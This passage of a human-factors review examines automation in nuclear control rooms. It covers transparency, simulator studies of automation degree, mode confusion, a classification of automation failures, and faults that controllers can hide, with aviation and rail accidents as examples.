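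The 2009 experiment also differed from the earlier ones in its simulator, displays and tasks, and it varied staffing and scenario complexity. Any of these could have weakened the effect of transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson advised developers not to assume that the principle extends to agents.

### When to hide automation

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two opposite senses, which Skraaning and colleagues call seeing-into and seeing-through. Seeing-into transparency shows people how the automation works. With seeing-through transparency, the automation is so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task, as when a surgeon operates through a remote-controlled instrument. Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling seeing-into transparency "apparency" to avoid confusion.

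Electronic stability control in cars is a successful example of hidden automation. It corrects a loss of traction, and drivers would gain little from a display of each correction. Hidden automation went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The designers considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the warning for another system. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

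In two fatal 737 MAX 8 accidents, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots had to counteract a system whose actions they could not see. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, treat the accidents as a catastrophic failure of transparency with lessons for nuclear power. In their earlier report, they do not reject hidden automation altogether, and they speculate that MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree.

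The two examples suggest that designers should ask whether anyone has to take over when the automation goes wrong. Drivers are not expected to diagnose their stability control, but Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false activation of MCAS. Nuclear operators are the backup for much of their plant's automation, so designers should have a strong reason for hiding it from them. However, Skraaning and colleagues warn that extensive disclosure by advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators.

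Attainable comprehension is a middle course in which operators get a simplified rationale for the automation's decisions without having to follow its inner workings. The idea was developed with artificial intelligence in mind, since even the designers may be unable to trace how such a system reached its answer. However, a simplified rationale could sound convincing when the decision is wrong, and operators would have no independent way to check it.

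Research outside nuclear power does not settle how much information automation should show operators. A prominent military model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, adds information in three layers: the automation's goals and actions, the reasoning behind them, and the predicted outcome. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments based on this model and found inconsistent results. Task performance and trust sometimes improved with more layers, but the evidence on workload and situation awareness was weak. Designers had also put different information into the same layer, so experiments based on the same model were partly testing different displays.

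The benefits may also depend on whether the automation recommends a decision, a question that *Deciphering Automation Transparency* examines. Jamieson and Skraaning have returned to the subject in "Reviewing and Rethinking Automation Transparency", a paper listed in the programme for IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025).

### Separating the display from the division of work

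If a display can change how well crews handle the same automation, some of the harm that researchers attribute to the allocation may come from the display. Suppose an experiment tests two static allocations with two displays and gets these invented average scores:

| Allocation | Plain display | Explicit display |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | 80 | 82 |
| High automation | 62 | 76 |

High automation leads to a loss of 18 points with the plain display but only 6 with the explicit one. Researchers who tested only the plain display might recommend returning work to the operators, even though improving the display would remove two-thirds of the loss and keep the benefits of automation. The remaining 6-point loss might still justify changing the allocation.

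Halden never ran this experiment. Its human-centred automation experiments varied the display, and its procedure experiments varied the degree of automation. Given the 2001 result, it is reasonable to try a better display before changing a static allocation, at least for controllers, interlocks and other individual devices. The 2009 result gives much less reason to expect a display to be enough for an agent that carries out procedures.

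The display for an adaptive system has to show more than the display for a static one. In a static design, the crew learns in training which tasks the automation performs, so the display mainly has to show how those tasks are going. Operators of an adaptive system also need to know which configuration is in force, why it changed, and what the automation has done since it took over. If high workload triggers the change, they have to take in this extra information when they have the least time to read it.

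Designers could make the display adaptive too, showing details in quiet periods and only essentials in busy ones. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2024) found that researchers are moving away from constant, high transparency towards transparency that adapts. But operators would also have to keep track of the display's changes, and when information is missing, they may not know whether nothing has happened or the system has hidden it.

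In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately overall, but people who could choose how much information the automation showed were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. In the 2025 experiment with US Army aviators, a display that explained the automation's decisions did not improve awareness.

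## Nuclear simulator studies outside Halden

Researchers in Taiwan, mainland China, the United States and Sweden have also studied the degree of automation in nuclear control rooms. Most of their participants were students working on simplified simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that losses in such experiments may not carry over to trained operators in complex plants. If they are right, these studies should show clearer losses than Halden's did.

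### Speed and workload while the automation works

A reactor shutdown suits this kind of experiment because it is a long series of prescribed steps, some of which a computer can take over. *Evaluation of mental workload in automation design for a main control room* (Jou, Yenn and colleagues, 2009) compared manual with semi-automatic shutdown. According to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the NRC by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), automation reduced both workload and errors in this task. But the report also cites a finding by Jou's group that automating alarm resets did not reduce workload. In a 2006 experiment by Huang and others, automatic alarm reset was faster and took less effort than manual reset, but experienced operators preferred manual reset.

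Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) gave graduate students in Taiwan a shutdown task. With more automation, the students performed better and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of what was happening. The automation changed on a fixed schedule, so the experiment did not test adaptive allocation.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, used an emergency instead. A tube had broken in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. If operators respond too slowly, reactor coolant can escape to the environment through a relief valve. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects each handled the accident alone, on a four-screen simulator at the Hunan Institute of Technology. They did so three times in random order, with three versions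 of the procedure:

- on paper
- on screen, with links between procedures and to the controls
- on screen, with the plant values and equipment for each step also displayed automatically

None of these versions could carry out a series of steps by itself. Even so, the students' performance score was 6.6 points higher with the plain on-screen version than on paper, and another 15.3 points higher with the automatic display. Qing and colleagues do not explain how they calculated this score.

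Workload also fell with each version. Qing and colleagues call this a reduction in mental load, but of the six scales in their questionnaire, only physical demand changed significantly. The computer may therefore have saved the students from turning pages and searching for controls without making the accident easier to think about.

More automation can also add time pressure. Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, compared two ways of supervising a procedure for a plant that has lost all alternating-current power. Under management by consent, participants had to approve or override each automated decision. Under management by exception, the automation went ahead unless they objected within a set time. Watkins and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail.

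The 45 participants were students at the University of Central Florida. In each condition they worked through 25 steps, made up of 17 checks of an instrument or control, four periods of watching an instrument for a change, and four control actions. They also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent.

| Measure | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 8.8 s | 7.3 s |
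| Response time to the gauges | 12.5 s | 10.1 s |
| Low gauges noticed | 59% | 65% |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 19 | 28 |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 22 | 25 |

The students responded faster under management by exception, but felt more time pressure. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time limit for objections added to the demands. Overall workload did not differ significantly on this questionnaire, but the students' workload ratings during the task were significantly higher under management by exception. The two accounts differ on whether the students responded significantly faster to the gauges. Average response time may also have improved partly because the automation could move on without waiting for approval.

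Working with some automation still seemed easier than working with none. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and no automation, students rated their overall workload at 31, compared with 22 under management by consent. The participants were different and the tasks differed slightly, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that workload can fall when designers introduce automation and then level off or rise when they give it more authority.

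Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions. It averaged in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84, which Watkins and colleagues considered low for highly reliable automation. But the automation gave wrong results for two of the 25 steps, and an operator would have good reason to distrust a system with that error rate during an emergency.

In a follow-up experiment with 31 students, Watkins and colleagues kept the automation at management by consent and varied how precisely it highlighted the relevant controls. Overall workload was low, averaging about 17 out of 100, but the students responded correctly to only about 60 per cent of the low gauges. Reducing the work on the main task did not ensure that they paid attention to everything else, which matters for designs that rely on automation to let one crew watch several reactors.

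In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator. They defined these degrees using a decision ladder, a diagram of the mental steps between noticing a signal and acting on it. Two designs had the best combined results, one in which the automation acted with the operator's consent and one that was highly automated. However, a combined result can hide a loss of awareness.

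### What happened when equipment failed

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory that tested how people cope with faults. The experiments also compared a fixed, intermediate degree of automation with changes commanded by the operator, a comparison few earlier studies had made.

The simulated plant made a fictional chemical instead of electricity. Participants heated water, stored it, and mixed it with the chemical in two tanks, one for each customer. They had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits. The researchers chose two product streams to resemble a small reactor that supplies both electricity and heat.

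The plant had four designs. In the manual design, participants controlled everything. In the intermediate design, the computer warned participants when a quantity was about to leave its range, proposed a correction, and made the correction if they agreed. In the operator-commanded design, participants could hand over any of four parts of the process to the computer, but only if they had handed over every part upstream of it. In the automatic design, the computer ran the whole process, and participants could take over individual valves and pumps.

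In the 2014 experiment, 101 psychology students spent about an hour on the task. The intermediate and operator-commanded designs gave similar results. The students had little training, and many lost control of the process and never regained it, so the experiment was a poor test of either design.

For the 2015 experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the task over five days, and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown before the scored sessions began. Everyone used all four designs. Each 20-minute scenario included two changes to a customer's order and two pump faults. The table shows the average number of seconds per minute that something was out of range.

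| Design | Before an order change | During the change | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Operator-commanded | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The automatic design was best in all three routine periods and worst after a fault, a clear example of the routine-failure trade-off. In one kind of fault, a pump gradually lost flow with no message, whereas the automation in Halden's HAMBO experiment had visibly stopped. This difference makes the Idaho result especially relevant to the dispute over that experiment.

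Participants using the automatic design had to switch the faulty pump to manual before they could adjust it, which added some delay. The switch took a right-click and a menu choice, so it should account for only a small part of the 11-second difference from manual control.

Le Blanc and colleagues correctly concluded that operator-commanded allocation had not avoided the trade-off, although it did reduce it. In the minute after an order change, this design achieved 83 per cent of full automation's improvement over manual control, while after a fault it showed 56 per cent of full automation's deterioration. Total time out of range across the four periods was 21.3 seconds for the operator-commanded design, 22.2 for the automatic, 23.6 for the intermediate and 30.3 for the manual.

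That total includes one fault for every order change, but faults should be much rarer in a real plant. With ten order changes for each fault, the totals would be about 72 seconds for the automatic design and 106 for the operator-commanded one. Safety shutdowns might matter more than seconds out of range. They followed about 13 per cent of faults in the automatic design and 11 per cent in the operator-commanded design, but only 6 per cent in the other two.

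The shutdown figures depend heavily on one person, who faced 29 faults and had 23 of the experiment's total of about 50 shutdowns after a fault. Le Blanc and colleagues report averages without significance tests for the differences between designs. The times after a fault rise steadily from manual to automatic and are more convincing than the shutdowns, but 16 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

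### What the awareness scores measured

Qing and colleagues froze the simulator once in each run and questioned the students for three minutes. The students' share of correct answers was about 17 percentage points lower with the automatic display than with paper. They were worse at noticing the plant's condition and at predicting what would happen next. Their understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly, perhaps because all of them had studied nuclear engineering.

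Qing and colleagues attribute the loss to students looking less at the other three screens, because the automatic display gathered the necessary information on one. If they are right, the loss came from the layout as much as from the division of work. A designer might reduce it by keeping an overview of the plant beside the procedure. The result also counts against the idea that serious losses begin only when automation starts to choose actions, since this automation only found and displayed information.

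The Idaho awareness scores are much less informative. In 2015, the researchers froze each scenario three times and asked participants which of the seven quantities were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. Participants averaged 6.83 out of 7 on current conditions with manual control and about 6.95 with the other designs. This question was easier with automation because usually nothing was out of range. Participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 on recent events with manual control and 5.73 with full automation.

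Le Blanc and colleagues interpreted the second result as a loss of awareness, but a difference of 0.08 points is too small to support much of a conclusion. The questions were so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), reporting on the same research programme in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, recommended using participants' own ratings alongside objective measures, partly to detect this problem. Participants rated their spare mental capacity slightly higher with the operator-commanded design (5.6) than with full automation (5.5), the intermediate design (5.1) or manual control (4.8).

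The same people took almost three times as long to bring the process back into range after a fault with full automation as with manual control, although their awareness scores hardly differed. Most of the freezes for awareness questions probably came when nothing was wrong. Asking questions just after a pump began to lose flow would have better tested whether they were ready to take over.

Schreck's experiment did not measure awareness. Watkins and colleagues reasonably warn that faster responses may come with reduced awareness, but their data cannot show whether this happened.

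### Turbine operators at Swedish plants

*Automation Inflicted Differences on Operator Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Andersson and Osvalder, 2007) examined manual and automatic work by turbine operators at Sweden's Ringhals plant. The operators use automation in their daily work and can start up a turbine automatically or by hand, step by step. Their performance and workload depended more on time pressure and on how critical the situation was than on the level of automation.

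Operators directed their attention differently in manual and automatic sequences. Andersson and Osvalder describe operators doing manual work as "closer" to the process, and say that operators need better information from the displays as automation increases. They suggest "control gates", points at which the operator must confirm that an automatic sequence is proceeding as expected. This is a form of management by consent in which the operator gives approval only at selected points.

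Andersson and Osvalder could not propose general guidelines because the situations they compared differed too much in other ways. Halden's 1998 study had the same problem. If operators tend to use automation when work is calm and manual control when it is urgent, the urgency could hide a positive or negative effect of the automation.

In the thesis *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems in Control Room Settings*, Andersson (2010) analysed how turbine operators fall out of the loop and how they lose manual skills through too little practice, both in training and at work. The analysis drew on interviews with operators and on time spent with them during simulator training and ordinary shifts at Ringhals and Oskarshamn. A related paper in the thesis traces the out-of-the-loop problem to causes at four levels of the organisation, so changing the division of work in the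 control room might not be enough to solve it.

This is evidence that professionals recognise these problems in real plants, but interviews cannot show how often operators lose track or whether a different degree of automation would make this less frequent.

### Comparing the studies

The table shows the effects of more automation in each study. A dash marks a point with no reported result or detail.

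| Study | Participants | Realism | Did automation or equipment fail? | Performance | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) | Graduate students | Simulated reactor shutdown | — | Better | Lower | Worse |
| Qing and colleagues | 20 students | Digital control room, one operator | Plant accident, but automation worked | Better | Lower, mainly physical | Worse |
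| Le Blanc and colleagues, 2014 experiment | 101 students | Simplified chemical plant | Yes | Intermediate and operator-commanded similar | — | No difference |
| Le Blanc and colleagues, 2015 experiment | 16 laboratory employees | Simplified chemical plant | Yes | Better in routine work, worse after faults | Lower | Almost no difference |
| Schreck and colleagues | 45 students | Reactor panels without a working plant model | Yes, two wrong checks | Faster | More time pressure | — |
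| Yang and colleagues | — | Simulated steam generator control | — | Consent and high automation best overall | — | — |
| Andersson and Osvalder | Plant operators | Work at Ringhals | — | Time pressure and criticality mattered more | Time pressure and criticality mattered more | Attention differed |

Only the 2015 Idaho experiment reports how performance after a fault changed with the degree of automation. Schreck's automation also made mistakes, but the published results include response times and not how often students in each condition caught the mistakes. The improvements in the other rows are therefore little evidence of how people would cope if the automation failed.

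### Whether the awareness loss is limited to novices

The two studies that found a clear loss of awareness both used students, while awareness rose with automation among the licensed operators in Halden's HAMBO experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning's argument predicts this pattern. But the 101 students in the 2014 Idaho experiment showed no clear loss, so inexperience does not always produce one. Le Blanc and colleagues thought their novices may have known too little about the process to have much awareness to lose.

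The studies also measured different things. Qing's students answered questions about the plant while the simulator was frozen, and the HAMBO operators filled in the disputed questionnaire on important parameters afterward. The students worked alone, while the operators worked in crews. Any of these differences could explain the results as well as experience could.

Students can stand in for operators in some respects. Watkins and colleagues report that former operators and students had broadly similar workloads in earlier experiments at the same facility, with some differences in detail. They limit the comparison to procedures that people can follow without a deep understanding of the reactor. Awareness depends much more on that understanding, so similar workloads don't guarantee similar awareness. They also point out that when a new type of plant opens, its operators will have little experience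 with it either.

Participants in the Idaho study improved greatly with practice, from an average of 15.1 seconds out of range after a fault on the first day of scored trials to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. Licensed operators have far more practice, so their losses might be smaller. But Le Blanc and colleagues do not report whether the gap between manual and automatic control narrowed over the four days. If performance improved equally under both, the gap would remain even among highly skilled operators.

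A direct test would give students and licensed operators the same task, degrees of automation and questions. The Rancor Microworld, a simplified reactor simulator, would make this practical. Ulrich has already used it to compare students with operators on performance, situation awareness and attention. In a separate Rancor experiment, summarised by Watkins and colleagues, Hall and others compared three types of computerised procedure. The two more automated types improved performance and reduced workload in some cases. Combining the two designs would separate the effects of experience and automation, and repeating the combined experiment on a full-scope simulator would show whether realism also matters.

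Such an experiment would need a fairly large number of operators. In Qing's study, the students lost 16.5 percentage points of awareness between paper and the automatic display, with a standard error of 3.4. If researchers measured the operators' loss equally precisely, the difference between the two losses would have a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.4²), or 4.8 points, and would have to exceed about 9.4 points to be significant. The experiment could therefore show that operators were less affected than the students only if they lost less than about 7 points, so a loss of 10 would not be enough.

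## Mode confusion and failures that spread across automatic systems

Mode confusion means acting as if automation were in one mode or configuration when it is in another. It differs from losing track of the process, since a confused operator may be watching closely and know every pressure and level in the plant but expect the automation to do something it won't.

Rosenkrans (2008), reporting on a US working group on cockpit automation, gives a definition of mode confusion that covers two mistakes. A crew may be wrong about which mode is active, or know the mode but misunderstand how the automation behaves in it. A better mode display can correct the first mistake, but the second requires training or a simpler design.

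O'Hara and Higgins give the example of the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in "hold" mode, so neither they nor the automation controlled the speed. By the time the pilots tried to abort the landing, the aircraft was too slow, and it struck a seawall. Three passengers died. US investigators found that the complexity of the automatic flight controls and inadequate training in their modes had both contributed.

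O'Hara and Higgins use "modes" to mean different ways of performing the same function. A turbine controller, for example, may regulate speed before the generator is connected to the grid and power afterward. An operator who mistakes the mode will predict the automation's behaviour wrongly. A configuration is slightly different because it involves the division of duties, so an operator who mistakes it may also neglect a duty.

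### How belief and automation come apart

Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, define divergence as a mismatch between the state a person assumes a system is in and its actual state that is large enough to affect the outcome. They analysed eleven accidents involving mode confusion, eight of them with the autothrottle. In the other three, crews who were confused about other automation flew controllable aircraft into the ground. Accidents alone cannot show how often crews notice a mismatch in time.

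O'Hara and Higgins summarise a 2015 paper in which the same researchers described three kinds of divergence in the use of flight management systems and suggested remedies. The control-room examples in this table are invented.

| What happens | Control-room example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The automation changes, but the operator's belief does not | A turbine start-up program loses a temperature signal and switches to manual. The operator still expects it to open the steam valves. | Conspicuous feedback about the current mode |
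| The operator's belief changes, but the automation does not | The operator selects automatic feedwater control, but an interlock rejects the command. The operator moves on to another task. | Training, and cross-checks that verify the active mode |
| Both change, but differently | The operator selects automatic level control. The controller finds a fault in the level signal and holds the valve still instead. | Feedback and cross-checks together |

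A small label that changes from "auto" to "manual" is unlikely to give the turbine operator enough feedback. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that people monitor mode changes poorly and are often unaware of them. The operator therefore also needs a signal at the moment of the change.

Feedback about mode changes helps the feedwater operator less, because the mode has not changed and the display shows nothing new. A cross-check would require the operator to read the active mode after giving the command, and perhaps a colleague to confirm it. The check has to cover what the automation is doing, since a lit button may show only what the operator requested. A similar case in aviation is Kenya Airways Flight 507, where an automatic system was never engaged.

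A vague signal can make matters worse when the operator expects the system to enter one mode and it enters another. The operator hears a chime and takes it as confirmation of the expected change. The signal therefore has to identify the new mode, and the operator has to compare it with the intended one.

As the number of configurations grows, a much larger share of the possible mismatches are ones in which the automation and the operator's belief about it have both changed, but to different configurations. Suppose the belief is correct at the start and there are *n* configurations. After one opportunity for change, there are *n* − 1 ways for only the automation to have changed, *n* − 1 ways for only the belief to have changed, and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ways for both to have changed differently.

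| Configurations | Only the automation changes | Only the belief changes | Both change, but differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

These are only possible mismatches, and training or a good display could make most of them very unlikely. The third kind cannot occur in a system with two configurations, but it makes up two-thirds of the possible mismatches in a system with six.

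### Why adaptive allocation adds to the risk

Operators can confuse modes in static automation too, but in an adaptive system each change of configuration also changes the operators' duties. O'Hara and Higgins therefore treat awareness of the current configuration as a requirement separate from awareness of the plant's state.

In some control rooms, a computer may check plant values in one configuration and operators may check them in another. Nobody checks if the operators wrongly believe that the computer is doing it, whereas both check if the operators wrongly believe that it is their job, which wastes effort but does little harm. Duplicating control actions can be more harmful. For example, if an operator and an automatic controller both respond to a low water level, together they may add too much water. Designers should therefore consider what each mistaken belief would cause, and give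 the strongest warning when a duty passes to someone who may not expect it.

Operators who command or approve a change themselves are less likely to miss it, as the experiment with US Army aviators suggested. But a command can fail to take effect, and a change that one crew member makes can surprise the others.

Missed changes could add up in a crew. Suppose each of three operators has a 95 per cent chance of noticing any given change, and they notice independently. The chance that all three notice it is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. If the configuration changes ten times in a shift, the chance that nobody misses a change is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent.

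Real operators do not notice changes independently of one another, since a poor display could cause all three to miss the same change and a spoken announcement could alert them all. They also correct one another, and regular cross-checks would limit how long a mistaken belief lasts. If a crew checks its understanding against the display every 20 minutes, and changes occur at random times, a missed change will go undetected for about 10 minutes on average. That delay may be acceptable during a slow start-up but not in an emergency.

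The effort needed to use the automation matters too. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2012 simulator experiment in which professional pilots used either an easy or a clumsy interface to a flight management system. The interface made no difference to situation awareness in routine flying, but the clumsy one reduced it when pilots had to do an unexpected task. Designers could miss the same problem in a configuration display if they tested it only in routine operation.

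### What nuclear operators have faced

Most of this evidence comes from aviation. O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on adaptive automation in the nuclear industry, so designers have to look at related problems, such as the failure of computerised procedures.

In *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018) report a pilot study they ran at a training simulator in 2016. In these AP1000 tests, the researchers made the procedure system fail in three ways: it stopped evaluating steps correctly, lost track of the crew's place, or failed completely. Operators sometimes missed wrong indications and struggled to remember their place.

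Some of these failures make it harder than others for a crew to know the current configuration. A complete failure is obvious, so everyone knows that the operators must take over the computer's work. A failure in step evaluation can leave the screen looking normal, and the crew then believes that the computer is still checking the plant when they now have to do it themselves. This resembles a missed change of configuration, except that the automation has not detected the change either and so cannot alert the crew.

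Even a crew that knows the configuration may not know how far the work has progressed. After a complete failure, operators know they must continue without the computer, but they also need to know which steps are finished and which conditions the computer was monitoring in the background. An adaptive system that hands back a procedure must pass on the same information. Taylor and colleagues designed the pilot to explore operators' responses and find topics for further research, so it cannot show how often crews would make these mistakes.

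Halden's 2009 start-up agent raised a related problem. It could be working, paused until an operator pressed "Continue", or inactive in "Hand", leaving the whole start-up to the crew. An operator who looked only at the plant could easily confuse the last two modes, because the agent moved no equipment in either. The accounts of the experiment do not report that anyone mistook the agent's mode.

### Classifying automation failures

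Hidden modes are one of many ways automation can cause trouble without breaking down. Skraaning and Jamieson classified such problems in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), after reviewing three aviation safety events that did not fit a narrow definition of automation failure. They later revised the classification in response to fifteen commentaries. The table gives the four categories with control-room examples.

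| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automatic system loses power, or its hardware, program or control logic fails | A feedwater controller stops sending commands |
| Systemic automation failure | Automation, equipment and operating conditions interact badly | A working controller acts on a false level reading |
| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | The design hides, misleads, blocks or confuses | A controller enters a mode that the display doesn't show |
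| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set up, understand or manage the automation wrongly | An operator switches a controller off by accident |

Mode confusion can be a breakdown of interaction, as when a mode is unexpected or hidden, or a human slip or misconception, as when someone accidentally deactivates the automation or misunderstands how it works. The investigators' findings on Asiana Flight 214 include elements of both, since the design was complex and the training inadequate.

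A commentator asked how an elementary failure differs from a breakdown of interaction if both give operators misleading information. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped failures by how they work rather than by their effect on people. An elementary failure involves a loss of function, while a breakdown involves a weakness in the design of the interaction. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Technicians can repair a controller that has lost its display signal, but repairs won't make a controller less confusing if its designers never included that signal.

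Critics also objected that the classification does not connect causes with effects or help much with design. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they meant it only to help researchers create realistic failures for experiments. They could have included every unwelcome outcome of working with automation, but thought so broad a definition would be too vague to test.

Their complaint about existing experiments has some support from a review by Kanaan and Donmez, which Skraaning and Jamieson summarise. The review examined 164 studies of automation in road vehicles and matched 93 failure events to the classification. Eighty-two involved unexpected or hidden modes, and 22 involved takeovers that elementary failures could have caused. Only two studies used systemic failures, which arise from interactions between working systems.

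Many laboratory experiments also make automation fail at random. Participants can learn how often it fails, but not when to expect a failure. Suppose an aid fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and 9 of those failures occur among the 10 episodes in which a particular sensor is blocked. The aid is 99 per cent reliable overall, but only 10 per cent reliable when the sensor is blocked. An operator who understands this can concentrate on checking the sensor. Participants in an experiment that scattered the same 10 failures at random would have no chance to use such knowledge.

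### How failures spread

The Washington Metrorail collision of 2009, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, shows how a local fault can make a whole automatic system act on false information. Each track circuit detects trains on its section of line, but in one circuit a false signal mimicked a valid one, so the circuit failed to detect trains. A train being driven manually, below the authorised speed, stopped in this section. The train control system no longer detected it and kept sending speed commands to the train behind. The collision killed nine people.

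The control system operated on false information about the track. The detection fault affected trains in both manual and automatic mode, but the low speed under manual driving helped to leave this train standing in the faulty section. Investigators who examined only the circuit or only the driving mode would have missed how the two combined.

Shared equipment can spread a fault in the same way. Suppose two automatic systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the systems will fail together once in a million demands. But if both rely on a sensor that fails once in 10,000 demands, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. A second automatic system that uses the same information as the first therefore provides much less protection than it appears to.

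The outcome can also depend on which of two events happens first. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Roth, one of the commentators, found such "race" conditions in the automatic equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, where similar reactors had different outcomes after the same disaster. For example, a valve and its control logic might both be losing power. If the logic fails first, it may send a command to close while the valve can still move, but if the valve loses power first, the valve stays open. A crew that expects similar equipment to respond the same way could be wrong about one of the reactors.

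### A leak that a controller hides

In the 2024 presentation on highly automated plants, Skraaning lists automation that camouflages component failures among the systemic failures. Pulliam and colleagues described an example in 1983, a controller that hides a small leak by replacing the lost water. An example with invented figures shows how this concealment works and how a change of configuration can turn it into mode confusion.

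In normal operation, 10 cubic metres of water an hour enter the reactor's cooling circuit from a reserve tank, and the same amount returns to the tank. The controller keeps the level steady by adjusting the inflow, up to a maximum of 16 cubic metres an hour. The low-level alarm sounds when the circuit has lost 2 cubic metres.

| Situation | Inflow (m³/h) | Leak (m³/h) | Level | Low-level alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
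| Normal operation | 10 | 0 | Steady | None |
| Small leak, inflow fixed | 10 | 3 | Falling by 3 m³/h | After 40 minutes |
| Small leak, controller active | 13 | 3 | Steady | None while reserves last |
| Large leak, controller at its limit | 16 | 8 | Falling by 2 m³/h | After 1 hour |

With the controller active, the small leak lowers the level in the reserve tank instead of the circuit. If the tank holds 45 cubic metres above its own alarm point, the crew may get no level alarm for 15 hours. If another automatic system refills the tank, even that alarm may not sound, because the two systems keep both levels normal and so mask the leak.

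When the leak exceeds the controller's capacity, the level falls only at the rate of the loss the controller cannot replace. If the leak is 8 cubic metres an hour and the controller replaces 6, a crew that judges the leak from the level alone will estimate 2.

Suppose the crew's workload is low and an adaptive system returns control of the inflow to an operator during the small leak. The operator sets it to the usual 10 cubic metres an hour. The level starts to fall, and the alarm sounds 40 minutes later. Since the level began to fall after the handover, the operator may suspect a mistake in their own control or think the automation is still interfering, when in fact the handover exposed a leak that started much earlier.

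Skraaning and Jamieson cite two similar aviation cases. On Air Transat Flight 236, active automation hid a component failure. On Aeroflot Nord Flight 821, the automation compensated for unusual control conditions until it was disengaged. A handover display should therefore show how much the automation has been compensating. In the leak example, "inflow 13, normally 10" would be more useful than just a notice that the operator now has control.

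The plant computer could also estimate the leak from a water balance:

leak = inflow − outflow − rate of change of the water stored in the circuit

At a steady temperature, this gives 13 − 10 − 0 = 3 for the small leak and 16 − 10 − (−2) = 8 for the large one. The calculation can reveal a leak even when the level is normal, but its accuracy depends on the flow instruments. If each has an independent standard error of 0.5 cubic metres an hour, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.7. An alarm set at twice that error, or 1.4, should usually detect a leak of 3 but would usually miss a leak of 1. A real plant also has other signs of a leak, such as water collecting where it should not.

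Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that human factors specialists should concentrate on how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation works as designed. A display of the controller's effort would be a good example of such an interface. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers should find out how recurring failures happen before deciding how to prevent them. Improving the interface alone would not have solved the problem on the Metrorail, because an accurate display of what the control system had detected would still have shown an empty section of track. In such cases, operators need independent evidence about the equipment as well as a clear view of the automation.

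### Halden's experiments with single operators

Small modular reactors make these questions more pressing because their designers often propose more automation and smaller crews. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), no reliable operating experience yet supports the assumption that these plants need fewer operators.

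Halden obtained a small-reactor simulator in 2019 and installed three copies to represent a control room for several reactors (Blackett, 2023, *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research*). This basic-principles simulator reproduces the main behaviour of a plant in less detail than a full-scope simulator. Halden's researchers later set up HAMMSAT, a compact satellite of the main laboratory, for experiments on automation failures. HAMMSAT uses a single-reactor version of the simulator with its original displays and automatic functions.

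Skraaning's outline of a HAMMSAT scenario combines several systemic failures. The automation keeps working toward its set goals without detecting faults in the plant, and its activity hides those faults from the operator. Automatic systems counteract each other, and the automation does not detect when it has reached its limits. This is a much harder test than the stuck valve in the 2002 HAMBO experiment, which stopped the automated procedure and so alerted the crew.

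Operators take the test individually, so 24 operators provide 24 independent attempts at a scenario instead of the eight they would provide in crews of three. But they work without colleagues who might notice an unusual flow or question a diagnosis, so the results may overstate the difficulty for a full crew. The results also cannot show whether one crew member would miss a change that another had made.

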